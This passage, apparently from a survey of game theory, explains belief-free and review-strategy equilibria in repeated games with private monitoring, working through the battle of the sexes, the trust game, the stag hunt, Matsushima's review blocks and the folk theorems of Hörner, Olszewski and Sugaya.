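Olszewski gives a short proof that these are bounds for any signals and any discount factor. Every action in the regime is optimal for player 1, so he would lose nothing by always choosing the one that gives him the lowest payoff today. His equilibrium payoff therefore cannot exceed what he would get from this plan if player 2 treated him as well as the regime allows. Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, derives similar bounds for a related class of equilibria and calls the upper one a player's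 "secured" payoff. The lower bound is the familiar guaranteed minimum, except that player 2 can punish only with actions in her set. The maximum runs over all of player 1's actions because he can leave the regime if that raises his payoff.

In these formulas, adding actions to player 2's set can widen player 1's interval but never narrow it, because she gains ways to reward and punish him. But she must be indifferent among all the actions in her set, so each addition can lower her own secured payoff but never raise it. The same tradeoff applies to player 1's set.

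Ely and colleagues show that scrambling the players' signals never makes new belief-free payoffs possible. The noise-free formulas therefore describe the best payoffs that patient players can hope for, and the order in which δ goes to 1 and the noise goes to zero makes no difference.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting set is the whole region in the folk theorem, even when taking turns exploiting each other gives higher payoffs than mutual cooperation. Yamamoto (2009), in *A limit characterization of belief-free equilibrium payoffs in repeated games*, proved that the same formula gives the payoffs for any number of players when the noise vanishes. Ely and colleagues had expected games with more than two players to need a different method.

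### The battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, two players each choose between places B and O. If they meet at B, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If they meet at O, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they choose different places, both get 0. The stage game has three equilibria: meeting at B, meeting at O, and a mixed one in which each player goes to their preferred place with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3.

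The folk theorem region has five corners: (2/3, 2/3), (4/3, 2/3), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 4/3). Determining which of these payoffs belief-free equilibria reach requires the bounds for all nine regimes.

| Player 1's optimal actions | Player 2's optimal actions | L₁ | H₁ | L₂ | H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| O | O | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | O | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| O | B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
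| B and O | B | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B and O | O | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| B | B and O | 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| O | B and O | 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B and O | B and O | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the seventh row, player 1 always goes to B and player 2 is willing to go to either place. She can give him 2 by joining him or limit him to 2/3 by choosing B with probability 1/3, so his width is 4/3. But to be willing to go to O while he is at B, she must accept a payoff of 0 when she could get 1 by joining him, so her width is −1. In the sixth row, where player 2 always goes to O and player 1 is willing to go to either place, the widths are −1 for him and 4/3 for her.

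Neither regime works alone, but if the players use each one half the time, each player's average width is (4/3 − 1)/2 = 1/6. The game is therefore positive, and the mixture supports every payoff pair in which each player gets between 5/6 and 1.

These equilibria respond to private signals, but their payoffs are low. A couple who ignored all signals and tossed a fair public coin each time to choose the meeting place would get 1.5 each on average. Coins with other odds give every other efficient payoff pair from (2, 1) to (1, 2).

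The corner (4/3, 2/3) is out of reach. In every row of the table, 4L₂ − H₁ is at least 2, so the same holds for every average of the rows. Any belief-free payoff pair must therefore satisfy

4v₂ − v₁ ≥ 2.

At (4/3, 2/3) the left side is only 4/3, so the condition fails. If player 1 gets 4/3, player 2 must get at least 5/6. This condition and its mirror image leave the triangle with corners (2/3, 2/3), (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is the set of weighted averages of the three stage-game equilibrium payoffs.

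Ely and colleagues remark that the game would be negative if the better meeting were worth 3/2 instead of 2. For a general value x, the average width in the half-and-half mixture is positive when x²/(1 + x) is greater than 1, so the game changes from negative to positive as x passes the golden ratio, about 1.618. On both sides of this threshold, the set of payoffs consists of the averages of the stage-game equilibrium payoffs.

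### Trust and the stag hunt

In what Ely and colleagues call the one-sided prisoner's dilemma, only one player is tempted to cheat. Player 1 chooses whether to trust player 2, who chooses whether to be honest or cheat.

| | Player 2: honest | Player 2: cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: trusts** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: does not trust** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating is dominant for player 2, and player 1 wants to trust her only if she is honest, so the only stage-game equilibrium gives them 1 each. If actions were publicly observed, patient players could sustain trust and honesty in every period and get 2 each.

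In a belief-free equilibrium, player 1 gets at most 4/3. He has to deter cheating by withholding trust after some bad signals, so in some periods both of his actions must be optimal whatever player 2 has seen. But withholding trust from an honest player lowers his payoff by 2. The most he can get in those periods is 2/3, when player 2 is honest one third of the time and his two actions are equally good. If he trusts her in half of the periods, for up to 2 each, and both actions are optimal in the other half, he averages at most 4/3.

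Player 2 gets 2 in that arrangement. The players can raise her payoff to 7/3 without lowering player 1's by changing the mixture. In two thirds of periods, player 1 always trusts and player 2 is indifferent, and in the remaining third, player 1 is indifferent and player 2 cheats. All payoffs on the line from (4/3, 7/3) to (6/7, 18/7) are efficient, but the players cannot reach (2, 2), which has the highest total. The full set of payoffs they can reach has corners at both ends of that line and at (1, 1), (2/3, 1), (2/3, 2) and (4/3, 2).

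In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. If both hunt hares, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is a stage-game equilibrium, so sustaining the efficient payoff (4, 4) requires no future rewards or punishments.

Belief-free play adds new payoffs here. All the stage-game equilibria give the two hunters equal payoffs, whether they both hunt the stag, both hunt hares or randomise. In the regime where both actions are optimal for both hunters, each can get any payoff from 2 to 3, whatever the other gets, so (2, 3) and (3, 2) also become possible. The set of belief-free equilibrium payoffs has corners (2, 2), (3, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 3). It is smaller than the folk theorem region, which extends to (3.5, 2) and (2, 3.5).

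### A game in which patience is useless

In all these games, belief-free equilibria reach at least some efficient payoffs. Ely and colleagues also give a game in which they reach none.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1: B** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the stage game's only equilibrium, player 1 chooses T with probability 2/5, player 2 chooses L with probability 2/5, and each expects a payoff of 1/5. They could each average about 1/2 if player 1 always chose T while player 2 alternated between L and R. If actions were publicly observed, the threat of returning to the stage-game equilibrium would keep sufficiently patient players to this plan.

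Belief-free strategies cannot support any such arrangement. Suppose player 1 always chooses T and player 2 is flexible. Player 1's payoff can range from 1/5 to 2, a width of 9/5. Player 2 must be willing to choose L, which pays her −1, when R would pay 2, so her width is −3 and the two widths add up to −6/5. The sum is negative in every other regime too, except the one in which both players are indifferent between both actions, where each width is zero. The negative sum closest to zero is −1/5, which occurs when player 2 chooses R and player 1 is flexible, with widths of −2 for player 1 and 9/5 for player 2.

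The game is therefore negative. Noise can only reduce the widths, so the game stays negative for all signals. The only belief-free equilibrium payoff is (1/5, 1/5), even if the players are extremely patient and their private signals are almost always correct.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is exceptional

In Olszewski's prisoner's dilemma, player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to at most 1 by defecting and guarantee him at least 2 by cooperating, whatever player 1 does. Ely and colleagues identify this as the feature that makes the folk theorem hold. A player in a belief-free equilibrium must be indifferent among all the actions in the regime, so an opponent's action that rewards him must benefit him even when he chooses the worst of them. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement, but in the battle of the sexes, player 2 going to player 1's favourite place doesn't benefit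 him if he has gone elsewhere.

The table compares the lowest cap and the highest guarantee that an opponent can impose in each game, using mixed actions if necessary.

| Game | Lowest cap | Highest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 |
| One-sided prisoner's dilemma, player 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One-sided prisoner's dilemma, player 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Battle of the sexes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
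| Game with the single payoff (1/5, 1/5) | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The gap between the two numbers is a player's width when all actions are optimal for everyone. Only the symmetric prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt have a gap for both players. In the stag hunt, the guarantee of 3 is less than the payoff of 4 from a successful hunt, because a player who hunts hare gets at most 3, even when the partner hunts stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee equals the payoff from mutual cooperation, so when the noise vanishes, players lose nothing by treating each other well regardless of how the other acts.

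These examples rule out a general folk theorem in belief-free strategies, even as monitoring noise vanishes. Ely and colleagues concluded that such a theorem would need richer strategies, in which players' beliefs about one another's histories matter.

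## 2001 to 2012: judging the opponent over long blocks when signals are noisy

In Olszewski's prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only belief-free equilibrium if signals are correct 75 per cent of the time or less. Hitoshi Matsushima had shown in a 1991 example how little simple strategies achieve with private signals. He later avoided the accuracy limit by letting players collect many signals before they react. In *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring* (2001), he proved the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with almost no condition on accuracy, if the signals are conditionally independent. The published version is *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2004).

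### A test built from weak signals

The players divide the game into review blocks of T periods, an idea that Roy Radner had used in 1985 for a principal who judges an agent. As in Ely and Välimäki's equilibrium, each player is in one of two states, but now she stays in that state for a whole block. Player 2 cooperates in all T periods if she is in the reward state and defects in all of them if she is in the punishment state. She records her signals about player 1 but reacts only at the end of the block, when she counts the bad ones. If the count exceeds a threshold r, player 1 fails the review.

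Let q = 0.6, so that a bad signal has probability 0.4 after cooperation and 0.6 after defection. A single signal is weak evidence of which action was played. Over 100 periods, a player who always cooperates produces 40 bad signals on average and a player who always defects produces 60, each with a standard deviation of 4.9. If player 2 sets the pass mark at 50 bad signals or fewer, the cooperator fails with probability 0.017 and the defector passes with probability 0.027.

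Suppose that player 2 is in the reward state and that failing costs player 1 a fine f, measured in units of one period's payoff. In practice the fine is a higher chance that she will punish him in the next block. Let F(τ) be the probability that he passes if he defects in τ of the T periods. For very patient players, who can ignore discounting within the block, defecting throughout gains T. Player 1 is indifferent between always cooperating and always defecting if

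T = f[F(0) − F(T)].

His average payoff is then

2 − [1 − F(0)]/[F(0) − F(T)].

With a block of one period and a pass mark of zero, this is 2 − 0.4/0.2 = 0, which is worse than permanent defection. With 100 periods and a pass mark of 50, it would be 1.98.

### Cheating some of the time

That figure assumes that player 1 either cooperates or defects for the whole block. He can instead mix the two, which is very attractive when the pass mark is 50. If he always cooperates, he expects 40 bad signals, so he can defect several times at little risk. The table gives his total payoff over the block, after the expected fine, for pass marks of 50 and 45. The fine is 104.6 for a pass mark of 50 and 115.3 for a pass mark of 45.

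| Periods in which player 1 defects | Chance of failing, pass mark 50 | Total payoff | Chance of failing, pass mark 45 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 198 | 0.13 | 185 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 206 | 0.24 | 183 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 211 | 0.46 | 172 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 202 | 0.82 | 155 |
| 75 | 0.82 | 189 | 0.97 | 163 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 198 | 1.00 | 185 |

With the higher pass mark, player 1 does best by defecting about 27 times. With the lower one, he does best by either cooperating throughout or defecting throughout.

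A single defection changes the result of the review only if the other 99 signals include exactly r bad ones. It raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.2, so its expected cost is

0.2 × f × (the probability of exactly r bad signals in the other 99 periods).

This is 0.18 at r = 50, far below the gain of 1. It is 1.01 at r = 45 and 0.76 at r = 46, so 45 is the most lenient pass mark that works.

We only need to check the first defection. As player 1 defects more often, his average count moves towards the pass mark and then beyond it, so the expected loss from one further defection first rises and then falls. The first defection loses him more than 1, and all 100 together lose him exactly 100, so any number in between must lose him more than it gains.

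Under the stricter pass mark, honest players now fail 13 per cent of their reviews. Longer blocks lower this failure rate. The table gives the most lenient pass mark that deters partial cheating at several block lengths, again for very patient players. The likelihood ratio is a constant defector's chance of failing divided by an honest player's.

| Block length | Pass mark | Honest player fails | Likelihood ratio of failing | Average payoff in the reward state |
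|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 0.268 | 3.4 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 45 | 0.131 | 7.6 | 1.85 |
| 400 | 175 | 0.057 | 17 | 1.94 |
| 2,500 | 1,050 | 0.020 | 50 | 1.98 |

A single bad signal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. As in one-period tests, the loss from undeserved punishment is the gain from defecting divided by (likelihood ratio − 1), but a long block can make the ratio as large as one likes.

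Matsushima had to show that the pass mark can be far enough above the honest average that honest players almost never fail, yet close enough that one extra bad signal often changes the result. The chance that a single signal changes the result falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, while the fine grows in proportion to T. The expected penalty for one defection would therefore grow like √T if the pass mark stayed a fixed number of standard deviations above the average. The pass mark can thus move outwards as T rises, from about one standard deviation above the average at T = 100 to two at T = 2,500.

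### The punishment state and the need for patience

When player 2 is in the punishment state, she gives player 1 a bonus for passing instead of fining him for failing. In Ely and colleagues' reworking of the construction, he gets the bonus only if all T signals are good. This makes the proof short, but it requires δ to be extremely close to 1. At T = 100 and q = 0.6, even a constant cooperator passes with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so the bonus has to be so large that δ must lie within 10⁻²⁴ of 1. That is acceptable for a theorem about the limit as δ approaches 1. A much milder test also works in Olszewski's game. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting in either state, so player 2 can use the pass mark of 45 in both, with a bonus equal to the fine. Player 1 then gets 1.002 on average in the punishment state.

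Even with this test, the players must be very patient, because player 1 gains from an early defection immediately but bears the loss only after the review. With a pass mark of 45, the loss from the first defection barely exceeds the gain, so δ must be at least about 0.9998. A pass mark of 44 lowers this requirement to about 0.995, but it also lowers the payoff in the reward state to 1.78.

For firms that check their sales weekly, a block of 100 periods lasts almost two years. A firm that discounts profits at 5 per cent a year has a weekly δ of about 0.999, which is high enough for the pass mark of 44. An honest firm would fail about 18 per cent of its reviews, and after each failure its rival would start a punishment block with probability 0.16.

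Player 2 sets the pass mark and the fine based on how accurate her own signals are. Player 1 doesn't need to know that accuracy as long as he trusts her to set both correctly. Matsushima's 2001 theorem allows for players who know nothing about how their opponent's signals work.

### Halfway through a block

Suppose player 1 has cooperated for 60 periods and has received mostly bad signals about player 2. He can infer that she is probably in the punishment state, since she takes the same action throughout the block. He still has no reason to start defecting. Whether she is rewarding or punishing, a player does best to continue with the action he has taken so far, be it cooperation or defection.

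If he learned that she had already recorded 46 bad signals, he would know that he had failed and would defect for the rest of the block. Under conditional independence, however, his own signals give him no information about her count. Whatever he has seen, he expects her to have recorded an average of 0.4 bad signals for each period in which he cooperated and 0.6 for each in which he defected. He therefore gains nothing by making his actions depend on his signals during the block, so it is enough to compare fixed sequences of actions, as in the table of partial deviations.

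Ely and Välimäki required strategies to be belief-free in every period. Matsushima required this only in the first period of each block, when both constant plans are optimal whatever the players have seen in earlier blocks. Within a block, player 1's plan is optimal only given what he believes about player 2's current count, and independence makes this belief easy to calculate.

### Other games with two actions

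Ely and colleagues extended the method to all two-player games with two actions per player. Their proof first requires each player to repeat one action throughout a block, which turns the block into a single long period with discount factor δᵀ and almost perfect monitoring. The theory of regimes then applies directly, with one regime drawn for each block. Next, they lift the restriction and choose the pass marks so that neither player wants to vary his action within the block. This second step works only because each player has two actions. Each player's signals must also depend on the opponent's action, but the dependence can be very weak.

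The construction requires player 2 to reward or punish with a pure action. If she randomised from period to period, player 1 could learn something about his chances of passing from his signals about her actions. The bounds on his payoff are therefore the earlier formulas for vanishing noise, with player 2 restricted to pure actions. If some regime distribution p gives both players a positive average width, then at any signal accuracy, patient players can attain every payoff pair in the interior of each rectangle that these bounds define.

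In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, mixed actions were never needed to reward or punish, so patient players with poor independent signals can reach every payoff that belief-free strategies achieve with almost perfect signals. In the one-sided prisoner's dilemma, the range of payoffs shrinks a little. Player 2 can no longer hold player 1, who decides whether to trust, to a payoff below 1, because only a mixed action could hold him to 2/3. The efficient payoffs from (4/3, 7/3) to (1, 5/2) remain possible.

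The battle of the sexes fails the condition. When player 1 always goes to B and player 2 is flexible, she can still give him 2 by joining him. But if she stays at O for a whole block, he can get 1 by switching to O, while a mixed action by her would have held him to 2/3. His width is now 1 and hers is −1. If the players use this regime and its mirror image half the time each, both average widths are zero, and no other combination does better.

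### More actions and more players

Yamamoto named these strategies and worked out what they can achieve in general. In a belief-free review-strategy equilibrium, each player holds one action throughout each block. At the start of a block, his plan must be a best reply whatever happened in earlier blocks and whichever constant action each opponent has chosen for the current block. The requirement about opponents' current actions is stronger than belief-freeness, which lets a player's best reply depend on the outcome of the opponent's randomisation in the current period. But the condition applies only at the start of blocks, so neither class of equilibria contains the other.

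Yamamoto proved that the pure-action bounds are exact for two players in the positive case, so the set of payoffs from these equilibria converges to the union of the rectangles as δ approaches 1. With more players, some points in such a box may not be feasible, so the set includes only payoffs that the players can generate with actions from the regimes. The theorem requires independent signals that let each player distinguish all combinations of the others' actions, which usually means at least as many signals as combinations.

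If the players cannot give each other incentives, the only possible payoffs are averages of the pure equilibria of the stage game. In the battle of the sexes, these are the payoffs from (2, 1) to (1, 2), where the couple always meets. Unlike ordinary belief-free equilibria, equilibria of this kind do not always exist. In the game whose only belief-free payoff was (1/5, 1/5), a player who knows the opponent's constant action can always get at least 1. An equilibrium would therefore have to give each player at least 1, but the two payoffs never add up to more than 1. Repeating the mixed stage-game equilibrium does not qualify, because a player who knew the outcome of the opponent's randomisation would want to respond to it.

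A player with three actions is harder to test. Yamamoto gives the example of a signal that appears with probability 0.8 after one action, 0.5 after a second and 0.2 after a third. Over a long block, always playing the second action produces the same count as mixing evenly between the other two. The test therefore counts events that combine signals with a private random draw. Each event has one frequency after any action in a given group and another frequency after any action outside it. Player 2 ranks player 1's actions from most to least profitable for player 1 and runs a separate count at each step of the ranking. For each count he passes, player 1 earns a bonus equal to the payoff he gave up at that step.

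With three or more players, several opponents may have to punish the same person together, although each has seen different signals. In Yamamoto's construction, the players communicate through their actions in some blocks, then use further blocks to settle disagreements about what those actions meant. This yields a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players and any amount of independent noise. It also gives nearly efficient equilibria in many price-cutting games where firms have different costs or demand.

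### Correlated signals

Block tests stop working if both players see the same signals. Suppose player 1 sees every signal that enters player 2's count. If at most 35 signals are bad after 90 periods, the count cannot exceed the pass mark of 45, so he can defect in the last ten periods without risk. An honest player is in this position nearly half the time. He also has no reason to cooperate if the count reaches 46 early, because he has already failed.

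Imperfect correlation has a similar effect. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, describes a year of daily signals that are good with probability 0.6 after cooperation. A player who cooperates all year should produce about 219 good signals. A standard above 250 would punish cooperative players almost every year, so a player who has already produced 250 can't be required to produce more. If the players' signals are correlated, he may guess from the signals he has seen that he has reached this point, and stop cooperating.

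Yamamoto proved that every payoff in the limiting set under independent signals remains attainable under any monitoring structure close enough to independence, including one with slightly correlated signals. The two-player example shows why. A plan that holds one action throughout the block doesn't respond to signals, so correlation leaves its payoff unchanged if each signal is as accurate as before. Plans that do respond are strictly worse under independence, and for a block of fixed length, they remain worse if the correlation is small enough.

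Cartels, however, face large common shocks such as recessions. Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, found a way to handle signals that are correlated only through an unobserved shock. Each firm counts occurrences of an event whose probability depends on the rival's price but not on the shock. Here is an example with four levels of weekly sales.

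| Rival's price and market demand | Very low sales | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed price, boom | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Agreed price, recession | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Price cut, boom | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Price cut, recession | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a firm counted weeks of low or very low sales, its count would be much higher in a recession, and the rival could guess this from its own sales. Suppose the firm instead counts weeks in which its sales are either very low or high. The probability of such a week is 0.4 if the rival keeps to the agreed price and 0.6 if it cuts its price, in both booms and recessions. The rival can then learn something about demand from its own sales but nothing about the firm's count, so the 100-period test works as before.

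Such an event exists for almost all signal structures of this kind if each firm has at least as many possible signals as there are combinations of rival actions and shocks (four in the example). Contrary to Stigler, Matsushima concluded that sufficiently patient firms can sustain the full cartel price without communicating, even though each can cut its price secretly. The firms need to know how sales respond to price cuts in each state of demand, because the probability of a wrongly chosen event would again depend on demand.

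*Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* takes another approach to correlation, obtaining near-efficiency with noisy, correlated signals provided that a player can infer more about the opponent's signal from his own action than from his own signal. Yamamoto notes that a later version of this result, by Fong, Gossner, Hörner and Sannikov, requires at least one signal to be strong evidence of a defection, and that it does not reach every payoff in the folk theorem.

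Under general correlation, the players must agree on when one of them may stop cooperating within a block, even though neither can see the other's count. Sugaya's 2012 paper solves this by letting the players talk to each other.

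## 2006 to 2022: folk theorems for general games

Ely and colleagues had shown that belief-free strategies cannot give a folk theorem for most games, even with almost perfect signals. In *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (2006), two of them, Hörner and Olszewski, obtained one by dividing the game into blocks and requiring strategies to be belief-free only at the start of each block.

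### Two plans for each block

With two players, the construction works as follows.

1. Each player begins a block with one of two plans. The good plan gives the opponent a high payoff over the block, and the bad plan gives her a low one.
2. The players reveal their plans through their actions at the start of the block.
3. The two plans together determine what the players do for the rest of the block.
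4. At the end, each player uses what he has seen to decide which plan to adopt next. A player with the good plan can fine the opponent by becoming more likely to switch to the bad one. A player with the bad plan can pay her a bonus by becoming more likely to switch to the good one.

Each player sets the fines and bonuses so that the opponent gets the same total payoff from a block under either of her plans. The opponent is therefore willing to adopt either plan at the start of a block, whatever the player has seen and whichever plan he has chosen.

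This construction resembles Ely and Välimäki's two-state strategy, with blocks in place of single periods, but the indifference is much easier to achieve. In a belief-free equilibrium, a player must be indifferent among several actions within a single period, before her opponent can adapt to her choice. In the battle of the sexes, for example, she must be willing to go to one place while he waits at the other. In a block, he learns her plan in the opening periods and can adapt to it, so a mismatch lasts only a few periods and has little effect on her average payoff over a long block.

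### A block in the trust game

The one-sided prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. If player 1 trusts player 2, both get 2 when player 2 is honest, but he gets 0 and she gets 3 when she cheats. If he does not trust her, each gets 0 when she is honest and 1 when she cheats. In a belief-free equilibrium, player 1 gets at most 4/3.

The block in this example lasts 41 periods, and we assume for now that signals are perfect and the players are very patient. The players announce their plans through their actions in the first period. Player 1 trusts if he has the good plan and withholds trust if he has the bad one. Player 2 is honest if she has the good plan and cheats if she has the bad one. They then continue as follows.

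- Player 1's good plan is to trust in every period.
- Player 1's bad plan is to trust in periods 2, 4, 6 and so on, and to withhold trust in the others.
- Player 2's bad plan is to cheat in every period.
- Player 2's good plan depends on his announcement. If he announced the good plan, she cheats only in periods 5, 9, 13 and so on up to 41. If he announced the bad plan, she is honest when he is due to trust and cheats when he is not.

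The table gives each player's total payoff over the block, with player 1's first.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan | Total before adjustments | Adjustments | Total after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 62, 92 | −2, 0 | 60, 92 |
| Good | Bad | 0, 123 | +41, −31 | 41, 92 |
| Bad | Good | 60, 60 | 0, +21 | 60, 81 |
| Bad | Bad | 21, 81 | +20, 0 | 41, 81 |

After the adjustments, each player's total depends only on the other player's plan. Player 2's bad plan adds 1 to player 1's total each time he trusts her, and player 1's bad plan adds 1 to her total each time she is honest. Player 1's good plan subtracts 1 from her total each time she cheats outside periods 5, 9, 13 and so on. Player 2's good plan subtracts 2 from his total if he announces the good plan, and slightly more than 1 each time he then withholds trust.

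Neither player can get more by behaving differently. If player 2 has the bad plan, for example, player 1 gets 1 by withholding trust and 0 plus a bonus of 1 by trusting, so he cannot get more than 41. A player carries out a fine or bonus by changing how likely he is to adopt each plan in the next block. At δ = 0.999, player 1 imposes the fine of 31 by adopting the bad plan for the next block with probability about 0.12.

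If both players keep to their good plans, their average payoffs are about 1.46 and 2.24. With longer blocks, the opening period and the fine of 2 matter less, and the payoffs approach (1.5, 2.25), which is efficient. Belief-free strategies cannot approach this point because they require player 1 to be willing to withhold trust even from an honest player, which lowers his payoff by 2. In the block, he withholds trust when he expects player 2 to cheat, so he strictly prefers to.

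### Beliefs inside the block

Player 1's expectation may be wrong if the signals are noisy. Suppose he announced the good plan, but player 2 misread the announcement. She cheats in period 3 because she expects him to withhold trust. If he gets a signal that she cheated, then, assuming she has the good plan, either that signal is wrong or hers was wrong in period 1. Each explanation involves one error, so they are equally likely if the signals are independent and equally accurate. If he gets another signal of cheating in period 7, he can be almost sure that she misread him, and he would rather withhold trust when she is due to cheat.

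His best action thus depends on what she has seen, so the strategy is not belief-free inside the block. If he changes his behaviour after such an error, her payoffs change too, and the fines and bonuses need correcting. A full proof must specify both the behaviour after errors and the corrections, and the two must be consistent with each other. But in a block of fixed length, errors become rare as monitoring approaches perfect, so behaviour after them has little effect on average payoffs.

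This simple version of the block can raise player 1's payoff to about 1.6. Under the bad plan, he keeps trusting on schedule even if player 2 cheats him every time, so the plan can hold her payoff down only if it limits how often he trusts her. To get closer to (2, 2), he must stop trusting her within the block once she cheats. She then gains 1 from cheating and loses 1 in each remaining period, so the block must be long enough for the loss to outweigh the gain. Sugaya gives this as the reason Hörner and Olszewski need many periods in a block.

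Such punishments require the players to agree at least roughly on who has deviated. Almost-perfect monitoring makes this possible because each player can be nearly certain that the others saw what he saw.

### The theorem for almost-perfect monitoring

Hörner and Olszewski's theorem covers all games with finitely many players and actions in which the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs has full dimension. With two players, this means the set has positive area. The condition fails, for example, when both players always get the same payoff, because nobody can then reward one without rewarding the other. When the condition holds, sufficiently patient players can get any payoffs in the interior of the set if monitoring is close enough to perfect.

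The theorem lets the punishing players randomise, which can hold an opponent to a lower payoff than any fixed action could. The players don't need to communicate or observe a public random draw. In a later paper, Hörner and Olszewski add that the errors in the signals may be correlated in any way.

In the game whose only belief-free payoff pair is (1/5, 1/5), the players can now approach every pair in the triangle with corners (1/5, 1/5), (4/5, 1/5) and (1/5, 4/5).

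With more than two players, each one chooses a plan that is good or bad for the next player in a circle. Each player's payoff still depends on one other player's choice of plan, but the whole group may have to join in punishing a deviator.

### Signals that are almost public

Monitoring is almost public if all players receive the same noisy signal with probability close to 1, even if the signal is only weakly informative about their actions. Hörner and Olszewski (2006) extended the folk theorem to this case in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, a draft of an article they published in 2009. They adapted the strategies for public signals and did not use belief-free blocks.

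Strategies that depend on the entire past can fail because a single disagreement between the players' signals may have permanent effects. Suppose two players' signals agree with probability 0.999 in each period. The probability that they have agreed throughout the last 20 periods is 0.98, but for the last 5,000 periods it is only 0.007. A player who uses the entire past will eventually be unable to rely on the other having seen the same signals. If the strategy depends only on the last 20 signals, the players nearly always agree on those signals, and any disagreement stops mattering after 20 periods. Mailath and Morris (2006) studied when equilibria for public signals survive this slight loss of agreement. Strategies with limited memory survive it much more easily than grim trigger does.

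Hörner and Olszewski showed that patient players lose almost nothing from limited memory when signals are rich enough and players can use different strategies. Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota had given an example in 2005 in which limited memory lowered the attainable payoffs, however long the memory. In their example, all players had to use the same strategy, and the signals did not meet the usual conditions of the folk theorem for public monitoring.

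In their construction, the players alternate between long regular phases and short communication phases. During a regular phase, they follow the strategies of Fudenberg and colleagues for public signals, which keep track of the payoffs each player is owed. They then use their actions in the communication phase to announce these payoffs, after which they can forget how the payoffs arose. At δ = 0.999, a communication phase of 10 periods reduces the weight on later payoffs by only 1 per cent, while a regular phase of 5,000 periods removes almost all of it.

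The actions that serve as messages also affect the players' payoffs, so a player could be tempted to send a false message. A public random draw determines what follows each communication phase. Usually, the players play to produce the announced payoffs. Occasionally, they instead compensate each other for the payoffs earned while communicating, which makes every message equally profitable and removes the temptation.

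The result is weaker with two players. It covers only payoffs above those of a strict equilibrium of the stage game, in which each player would lose by changing his action. A player would not honestly report that he is owed the lowest possible payoff, so his opponent must be able to impose it on him. Since both players need this power, they can impose the lowest payoff on each other at the same time. Hörner and Olszewski have the players then play the stage-game equilibrium, so the promised payoffs must be higher than the equilibrium payoffs.

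The theorem also requires at least as many signals as there are combinations of actions, which means at least four when two players have two actions each. The players need a public random draw in every period, and the length of memory grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

### General private signals

Neither theorem covers Stigler's firms. Their sales figures are unreliable and differ from firm to firm, so a firm cannot be almost certain what its rivals did or saw. Kandori had called the folk theorem for general private monitoring one of the "best known long-standing open questions in economic theory".

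Sugaya's 2022 article answers this question for two players. The theorem holds for almost all signal structures in which each player has enough different signals. The signals need not be accurate, almost public or conditionally independent, and the game need not resemble the prisoner's dilemma. The players need not communicate or use a public random draw. In a 2011 draft, which states the theorem for any number of players, Sugaya puts the required number of signals for each player at six if both players have two actions, and requires the payoff set to have full dimension.

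Sugaya's players also start each block with a generous or a harsh plan, and both plans are best replies to whatever the opponent has seen. He calls this property "phase-belief-free". A misunderstanding in one block therefore does no harm in the next. Within the block, signals are too poor for players to react to them one at a time, so they have to collect them, as in Matsushima's reviews. Each block has three parts:

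- a short opening in which the players tell each other their plans;
- L review rounds of T periods each;
- a closing report in which one of the players tells the other what he has seen.

The length T grows with patience as 1/√(1 − δ), so it is 100 at δ = 0.9999 and 1,000 at δ = 0.999999. The number of rounds L stays fixed. As δ approaches 1, a block therefore contains more signals, but its share of the players' total discounted payoff shrinks to zero.

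### What happens in the review rounds

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if signals are correct 60 per cent of the time, each missing good signal must reduce player 1's payoff by 1/(0.6 − 0.4) = 5 to deter him from defecting. If player 2 imposed this penalty for every bad signal, player 1 would lose everything he gains from cooperating, as he does with a review block of one period.

She can charge less by comparing the number of good signals with a standard slightly above its average of 0.6T. Write the standard as (0.6 + 2ε)T. She fines player 1 for the shortfall from it, which is small on average. If he exceeds the standard, she has to give him a refund, but she can only fine him overall, not reward him. She therefore adds a fixed fine large enough to cover the biggest refund possible in one round. Player 1's expected loss per period is then

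5(1/L + 2ε).

With L = 100 and ε = 0.005, this is 0.1, so he earns about 1.9 by cooperating.

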